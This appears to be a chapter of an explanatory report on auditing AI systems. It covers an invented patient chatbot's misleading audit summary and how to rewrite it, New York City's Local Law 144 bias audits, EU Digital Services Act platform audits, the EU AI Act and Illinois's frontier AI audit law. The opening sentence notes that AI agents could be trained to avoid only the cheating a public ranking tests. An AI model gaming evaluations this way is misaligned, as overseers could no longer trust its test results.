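A public ranking could have the same effect on AI agents if developers train them to avoid only the kinds of cheating that Gray Swan tests. Auditors should therefore add new tasks regularly and check whether improvements carry over to them.

### Rewriting a misleading summary

Suppose the developer of CareChat, an invented chatbot for patients, publishes this summary:

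> Independent auditors have found CareChat 99% safe. It outperformed its closest rival and is ready for patients everywhere.

Each claim has some basis. The auditor asked 1,000 questions, and doctors judged 12 of the answers dangerous, so 98.8% were not. However, eight of the 12 dangerous answers were among the 100 that dealt with emergencies. The rival's score came from a different set of questions. A sound summary of the same audit might read:

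> **CareChat is not safe to rely on in an emergency.** It gave dangerous answers to 8 of 100 questions about emergencies (95% confidence interval 4% to 15%). The health regulator's limit, set before the test, is 1%. On the other 900 questions, it gave 4 dangerous answers. Northfield Testing put 1,000 written questions to CareChat 3.1 between 4 and 15 May 2026. Three doctors judged the answers, and disagreed about 9 of them. CareChat's developer chose Northfield and paid for the audit. Northfield could ask questions but could not inspect the model or see patients' real conversations. The audit covered adults' questions in English, but not children's questions, follow-up questions or attempts to mislead the chatbot. The developer could remove confidential material, and removed one paragraph about training data that does not affect these findings. The findings apply only to version 3.1 and expire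 on 15 November 2026.

The new version is much longer, but a patient needs to read only the first sentence. A hospital can see that the audit did not cover children, and a journalist can see who paid for it. The new version omits the comparison with the rival because the two chatbots had not answered the same questions, and no wording could make the comparison fair. If the developer's advertising has room for only one line, it should use the warning about emergencies and link to the rest.

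## What have audits required by law shown so far?

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to publish summaries of their bias audits, so researchers can see the results of one complete set of audit rules.

| Choice | What Local Law 144 requires |
|---|---|
| Auditor | An independent auditor, whom the employer hires and who has no financial stake in the employer or the result |
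| Timing | An audit at least once a year |
| Measure | Impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two |
| Data | Records of the tool's real use, which employers may pool, or test data if there are too few records |
| Passing result | None, since the law sets no minimum ratio |
| Public summary | The latest results, on the employer's website |
| Penalty | $500 to $1,500 per violation per day |

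*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the rules don't settle how the auditor gets access to the tool, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it.

### Why silence is hard to interpret

The law covers a hiring tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, such as a manager's judgement. So two employers could use the same software and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and applicants have no formal way to challenge that decision.

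For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained 155 Cornell University students to search for audits as a job applicant might. In October and November 2023, the students checked 391 employers, most of which had hired Cornell graduates, and spent up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports (5% of employers) and 13 notices telling applicants that a tool would assess them (3%). Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, they found 14 reports and 12 notices.

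These figures do not mean that 95% of employers broke the law. An employer with no published audit may:

- use no such tool;
- never have heard of the law;
- have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool;
- still be looking for an auditor;
- have paid for an audit and kept the results private;
- have posted the report where the students didn't find it.

Only some of these are violations, and an outsider cannot tell which one applies. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". They also emailed the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York.

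Employers also have a reason not to publish their audit results. A low impact ratio doesn't violate Local Law 144, but federal discrimination law still applies, and a published ratio below 0.8 could help someone sue. The maximum fine for one continuing violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost much more.

Some evidence suggests that employers act on this incentive. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had not established an effective auditing regime. According to Wright and colleagues, several auditors in those interviews had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Interviewees also thought that many hiring tools on the market, perhaps most, would have ratios below 0.8. But only nine of the 386 ratios in the reports that the students found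 were that low, possibly because the employers with the best results were the most willing to publish.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from the law's first 16 months. They found 116 audits in 44 reports. Of this larger sample, 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. This looks much worse than nine in 386 partly because an audit counts toward the 53% even if only one of its ratios is low.

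The most common problem, found in 83% of audits, was that some applicants had not given their race or sex, and the auditor left them out of the ratios. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.90. Another 25 applicants did not state their sex. If all 25 were women and the tool rejected them all, it selected 45 of 125 women, and the ratio is 0.72. If it selected all 25, the ratio is 1.12.

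Gerchick and colleagues calculated such bounds for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. This is a worst case, because the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the other applicants, the share fell to 28%.

The kinds of data the law permits also caused problems. About 16% of the reports used test data, and some of it was worthless because it couldn't show how the tool treats real people. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, and another used data in which every group had the same selection rate.

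Real records can mislead too, because an employer may rely on an audit that pools records from many companies and includes few or none of its own. Reports posted by JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies seemed to share results from the same analyses of software sold by HireVue. The rules may well allow this, but applicants could not tell how the company they applied to used the tool.

For tools that give scores, the law's measure can also miss disparities in who gets interviewed. It compares the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants, but an employer may interview only the top few. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The official ratio is 1. If the employer interviews the 20 highest scorers, 16 men and 4 women, the ratio for interviews is 0.04 / 0.16 = 0.25.

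Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, because ratios for such small groups are unreliable. In the reports that Wright and colleagues examined, this removed 20% of the ratios, mostly those for Indigenous groups. Combining several years of records would be better than leaving out the same groups every year.

Despite these gaps, some companies made confident claims. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were free of "any biases". One auditor said tools had "passed" even when most applicants' demographic data was missing. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

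### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, examined how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, read the department's procedures, made test complaints and repeated one of its reviews. They published the results in December 2025 and called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

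The department relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells these bias audits and conducted the audits for a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' sample.

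The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the public posting. The department had not used its own investigation workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Its review also could not have found employers that failed to publish a required audit, because the 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had already published one.

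The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. The first point is weak. Most test complaints did not reach the department, so it would have seen little evidence either way. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to research why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. It also declined to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

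Sources disagree about whether the department may investigate proactively. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives it no power to do so, whereas the Comptroller concluded that it has this power but had rarely used it. If the Comptroller is right, the department could start looking for silent employers without a change to the law.

WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the city has increased the department's budget and staff, and that a new research and analytics division will help with complex investigations. The department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission. His priorities include algorithmic decision-making, but also pricing and subscriptions. The law firm advises employers to list their automated hiring tools now.

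### Audits of large platforms in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) sets extra duties for very large online platforms and search engines. Article 37 requires each company to hire an independent auditor at least once a year to assess whether it has met these duties. The company chooses and pays the auditor, which creates a familiar conflict of interest.

The auditor can give three opinions, which rules reproduced by Eurlexa define in more detail:

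- "Positive" means the auditor has reasonable assurance that the company complied.
- "Positive with comments" also means that it complied, but the auditor has remarks about the benchmarks or suggests improvements that would not change the conclusion.
- "Negative" means that it did not comply.

An auditor who cannot reach a conclusion issues a disclaimer instead. If the opinion is not positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable for them.

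Companies published the first two rounds of reports in late 2024 and late 2025. The first row of the table comes from Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* and the others from KPMG (2026).

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Companies or services with a negative overall opinion | 18 of 19 | 19 of 21 |
| Positive opinions | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
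| Negative opinions | 11% | 6% |

The top and bottom rows appear to conflict, probably because KPMG's percentages count opinions on individual duties, and one negative opinion is enough to make the overall opinion negative. Suppose an auditor judges 30 duties and each has an independent 6% chance of a negative opinion. The chance of at least one negative opinion is then 1 − 0.94^30, or about 84%. If the chance for each duty is 11%, it rises to 97%.

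It is therefore accurate to say that nearly every platform "failed its audit", but that description covers both a platform that broke one reporting rule and one that broke ten rules on protecting children. The specific duties each platform failed are more informative. In the second round, content moderation received the largest number of negative opinions, according to KPMG.

Audits may have been shallowest for the most important duties, those in Articles 34 and 35, which require platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks" such as harm to children or elections. In the first round, most audit opinions on these duties were positive or positive with comments, and only X received negative ones. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) explains that auditors checked whether platforms had documented a process, linked each risk to a response and kept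 their paperwork in order. A platform could meet these criteria even if its responses did not reduce the risks.

Auditors also issued four disclaimers on these duties, for providers that the European Commission was already investigating. The audits therefore gave the public no conclusion about some of the platforms that regulators were most worried about. The auditors may, understandably, not have wanted to prejudge an official investigation.

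Another criticism is that companies supply their own reference standards, the benchmarks for what counts as compliance. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) recommends that auditors, regulators and outside groups press for better ones. A platform that promises to review "most" reports of illegal content within a week can pass more easily than one that promises to review 95% within a day. An auditor may object to an easy benchmark in the comments but still give a positive opinion. The percentages of positive opinions are therefore hard to compare between platforms.

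Little is known about how well these audits test algorithms, according to Solarova and Pecher (2026). They examined reports on three duties: limits on profiling children, transparency about recommendations, and limits on using sensitive data to target advertisements. Paperwork alone is weak evidence that a platform meets duties like these. To check that a platform doesn't target advertisements at children, for example, an auditor could create test accounts with children's and adults' ages and compare the advertisements each group receives.

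### What the EU AI Act will require

The AI Act puts most of its checks before a system goes on sale, and providers carry out many of them themselves. Article 43 treats three kinds of high-risk system differently:

- For most uses on the Act's own list, including hiring, education and credit scoring, the provider assesses its own system.
- For biometric systems, such as software that identifies people by their faces, the provider may assess itself only if it has fully applied recognised EU standards or specifications. Otherwise, it needs a notified body.
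- For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the assessment follows those rules. If the product needs an outside body, that body also examines the AI.

A hiring tool would therefore need an outside auditor in New York but not in the EU, where companies will assess their own tools. However, the EU assessment covers more, including risk management, documentation, accuracy and human oversight, while the New York audit may consist of a few tables of ratios.

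General-purpose models have separate rules and a voluntary code of practice. The code calls for qualified outside evaluators to test the most capable models for systemic risks, in addition to the developers' own tests. A developer may skip the outside test if its model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through a full assessment, or if the developer searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. The second exception could matter a lot because evaluators are scarce.

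None of the high-risk assessments has become compulsory yet. Amendments that were in force by late July 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), postponed them:

| Rules | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses on the Act's list, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, one reason for the delay was to make sure companies had the necessary technical standards before the duties began. This is a more sensible order than the White House timetable, which puts the auditors before the standards.

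Some other rules started to apply in December 2026. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* lists two new prohibitions and a duty to mark AI-generated content from systems already on the market before August. The amendments also widen the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias. This could help auditors in Europe avoid the gaps in demographic data that weakened the New York audits, if people are willing to supply it.

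### Which US states require audits of frontier developers?

Illinois became the first state to require audits of frontier AI developers when its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. California and New York had already passed laws that require frontier developers to disclose safety information but not to hire an auditor. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the three laws as otherwise very similar.

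The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027. From 1 January 2028, each large frontier developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the law's rules on safety frameworks. A company that becomes a large frontier developer after that date has 90 days before the duty applies. According to Wilson Sonsini, the developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes, but may impose security measures.

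This would give auditors a legal claim to evidence that METR and others have so far received only with developers' permission. But the developer still hires the auditor and writes the safety framework that the auditor checks. A company with a vague framework could find it easier to comply than one that made precise promises.

The penalties are also small for companies of this size. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts them at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the state's attorney general can enforce them. A first penalty could therefore cost no more than an audit at the second AI Assurance Level. Bad publicity may deter developers more than the fine does.

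Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the law also reserves the regulation of AI to the state, which could stop cities such as Chicago from adopting their own versions of Local Law 144.

### Bad design or weak enforcement?

One way to tell these apart is to ask whether a problem would remain if every company obeyed the law and the regulator did its job. If so, the fault is in the audit's design.

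| Problem | Would it remain? | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Employers decide whether the New York law covers them | Yes | Cover every tool that ranks or rejects applicants |
| The ratio for scores ignores the employer's cut-off | Yes | Measure who gets an interview |
| Employers replace last year's audit with the new one at the same web address | Yes | Keep all audits in a public register |
| Platforms supply their own benchmarks | Yes | Let the regulator set minimum benchmarks |
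| 86% of New York audits omit the date the tool came into use, which the law requires | No | Check reports and fine employers |
| Complaints don't reach the right department | No | Fix the hotline |

New York's extra staff can deal with the last two problems but not the first three. Strict enforcement might even make the design faults harder to see, because the city would have many more published audits, each of which could still measure the wrong thing.

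Faults in a law's design can also make it harder to enforce. An inspector who finds no audit on an employer's website has to find out how managers use the software to know whether the employer broke the law. If the law required employers to register every hiring tool and explain any exemption, the inspector could start from a list. Gerchick and colleagues similarly recommend that employers send every audit to the regulator, which would publish them all in one place.

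### Do these audits reduce harm?

The results so far cannot show whether New York's law has reduced bias in hiring. Nobody knows how many employers there use automated hiring tools or how biased the tools were before the law. The published audits come from employers that chose to publish, so a rise in the average ratio could mean that the tools had become fairer or that more employers had hidden bad results. The law could even have made discrimination harder to detect, if employers switched to tools or procedures it doesn't cover.

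Negative opinions under the DSA may have fallen because platforms complied better or because they wrote easier benchmarks. The second round also included platforms that had not been audited before, which may explain some of the fall. Even if compliance did improve, a platform can meet a duty to publish clear terms and conditions without making anyone safer.

New York could get better evidence by using random assignment and independent checks, as the Gujarat experiment did. The department could randomly choose half of a group of employers for early inspection, and researchers could send matched applications to the whole group before and after the inspections. If the inspected employers then treated the applicants more equally than the others did, the inspections would be the likely cause.

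New York City's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) calls for a more modest study, a report on how algorithmic tools and automated hiring tools affect employees. The report could show how these tools change people's work, but it would miss the applicants the tools rejected.
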